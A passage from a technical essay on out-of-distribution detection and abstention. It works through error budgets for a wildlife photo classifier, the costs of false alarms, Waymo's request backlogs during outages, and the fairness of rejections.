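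Other work does not use a fixed test set. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model in which inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary can insert any number of them among ordinary ones. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found the best achievable balance between mistakes and abstentions in several versions of this model. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and d is 10, it makes at most 400 mistakes in 100,000 rounds and is expected to abstain on at most two ordinary inputs. The balance is much worse if the learner does not know the distribution and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. A learner that keeps its mistakes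 to about √T in T rounds must then sometimes abstain on about d√T ordinary inputs.

Robots pose a further problem because each action a robot takes affects what it encounters next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to systems that learn by imitating an expert. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, compares the learned policy with a few alternatives that also fit the training demonstrations. The simplest version stops as soon as one of the alternatives would act differently from the learned policy.

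In the experiments, an expert took over when the policy stopped. With a simulated pendulum made 40% heavier, a practical version of the method closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the policy and the expert. With the original pendulum, it stopped in only 2.4% of episodes. For a walking robot with motors at 40% of their original torque, it closed 51% of the gap. It closed 11% to 14% of the gap with milder changes to the robot. After a single shove at the start, it closed none of the gap because the later situations resembled those in training.

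The gains come partly from the expert, who had trained under both the old and new conditions. Goel and colleagues also note that the method may stop in nearly every episode after a large shift, and that their analysis assumes an expert who can take over at any moment without penalty.

### An error budget

These theorems bound what can go wrong in the worst case. A simple calculation helps more in choosing between a detector and better training for a particular system. Let π be the share of OOD inputs, and let e_ID and e_OOD be the model's error rates on the two kinds of input. The detector flags a share f of ID inputs and a share t of OOD inputs, and the model abstains on everything flagged. If being flagged is independent of being wrong within each kind, the error rate among answers is

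[(1 − π)(1 − f) e_ID + π(1 − t) e_OOD] / [(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − t)]

Suppose the reserve's model gets 5% of ID photographs and 60% of OOD ones wrong, and 100 of every 1,000 photographs are OOD. It makes 45 errors on the ID photographs and 60 on the OOD ones, for an error rate of 10.5%. A detector that flags 5% of ID photographs and 70% of OOD ones leaves 855 ID and 30 OOD photographs for the model to answer. The model gets about 61 of these 885 wrong, or 6.9%.

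| | 10% of inputs OOD | 1% of inputs OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.5% | 5.6% |
| ID error halved | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| Detector that catches 70% of OOD inputs | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Detector that catches 40% of OOD inputs | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| ID error halved, with the 70% detector | 4.4% | 2.7% |

When 10% of inputs are OOD, the better detector lowers the error rate more than halving the ID error does, and the weaker detector lowers it slightly less than halving does. When only 1% are OOD, halving the ID error lowers the error rate far more than either detector. The better detector becomes more effective than halving the ID error once the OOD share exceeds 6.4%, and the weaker one does once the share exceeds 11.8%.

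These detectors are within the range of current methods. When 5% of ID inputs are flagged, catching 70% of OOD inputs corresponds to an FPR@95 of 30%, and catching 40% corresponds to 60%. The improved method based on negative labels had an FPR@95 of 18% on textures but 61% on NINCO's unseen classes, so the weaker detector is more realistic for a new species that resembles a known one.

The result also depends on how often the model is wrong on OOD inputs. At an OOD share of 10%, the better detector beats halving the ID error only if the model is wrong on more than 39% of OOD inputs. Photographs of unknown species always meet this condition, but photographs of known species at a new camera site may not.

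The table keeps the OOD error at 60% after better training, which is too pessimistic when ID accuracy is a good guide to OOD accuracy. If the two accuracies follow a line with a slope of 0.7 on the scale that Miller and colleagues used, halving the ID error from 5% to 2.5% would also lower the OOD error from 60% to about 51%. The total error would then be 7.4% instead of 8.3%, still slightly higher than with the better detector. Better training would give the lower total error if it brought the OOD error below 46%. It cannot reduce the error on unseen classes in this way unless those classes are added.

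The independence assumption can fail in either direction. If a detector flags mainly the inputs that the model gets wrong, it would do better than the table shows. It would do worse if it flags strange but easy photographs and accepts a raccoon dog that looks like a badger.

### False alarms and the price of a rejection

The error rate among answers does not include the work that abstentions create. When 10% of photographs are OOD, the better detector flags 115 of every 1,000, and 70 of these (61%) are truly OOD. When 1% are, it flags 57, and only seven (about 12%) are truly OOD. It still wrongly flags 5% of ID photographs, but ID photographs now outnumber OOD ones by so much that most flags are false alarms. For half of the flags to be right in the 1% case, the detector would have to flag only 0.7% of ID photographs while still catching 70% of the OOD ones.

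Let c be the loss from an abstention as a fraction of the loss from an error. At a 10% OOD share, the detector reduces errors per 1,000 photographs from 105 to 61, and halving the ID error reduces them to 83. The detector also causes 115 abstentions, so its total loss is lower than with the halved ID error only if c is less than 0.19. At the reserve, labelling a photograph takes one minute and correcting an error takes 20, so c is 0.05 and the detector is the better choice.

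At a 1% OOD share, halving the ID error is better than adding the detector, even if abstentions carry no penalty. The detector is still better than no change if c is below about 0.12. It prevents about seven errors per 1,000 photographs, which saves the ranger 133 minutes of corrections but adds 57 minutes of labelling.

These calculations treat c as constant, although abstentions tend to cluster when a shift begins. Suppose 1,000 photographs arrive each hour and the ranger can label 60. If 1% are OOD, the detector flags 57 an hour and the ranger can label them all. If a new set of cameras raises the OOD share to 30%, the same detector flags 245 photographs an hour, and the backlog grows by 185 each hour.

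Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out the traffic signals. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived at once that they backed up, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic jams.

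According to a commentary from the Stanford research centre CIS, some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator handles each car's request separately. A request for help can therefore cause more disruption when other cars are also waiting, and a threshold based on the average disruption on a normal day would not account for this.

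An operator can also withdraw the whole system. In November 2026, Waymo temporarily paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not navigate flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Pausing the service avoids a queue of individual requests, but gives up the journeys the cars could have completed safely.

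### Who gets rejected, and whether to collect data instead

A detector's overall false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. If a detector flags 2% of the inputs from a group that makes up 90% of the ID data and 32% of the remaining ID inputs, its overall rate is still 5%. Jones and colleagues found that confidence thresholds can widen differences in accuracy between groups, and this detector would also answer some groups less often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system may withhold answers that would have been right, and that being singled out as unusual can itself harm people.

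Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in some applications. For example, commercial systems that classified gender from photographs of faces were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training images showed mostly light-skinned people. In such a case, the researchers would prefer a more diverse training sample, even at greater expense, or no machine learning at all. Kalai and Kanade likewise write that abstention should not become an excuse for failing to collect representative data.

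In the error budget, training on examples from the new setting often reduces error more than using the better detector. When 10% of inputs are OOD, training wins if it lowers the OOD error from 60% to below 24% and leaves the ID error at 5%. The model then answers every input. A few examples sometimes make a large difference, as a single slide from the fifth hospital did on Camelyon17.

New data can't help until someone has collected and labelled it, and nobody can photograph a species before it arrives. In the meantime, a detector can limit the damage and help find the photographs worth labelling. When 1% of photographs are OOD, the 57 that the better detector flags include seven that are OOD, whereas 57 chosen at random would usually include one or none. If the staff labelled only flagged photographs, the new training set would still lack the kinds that the detector misses, so they should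 also label some that it accepts.
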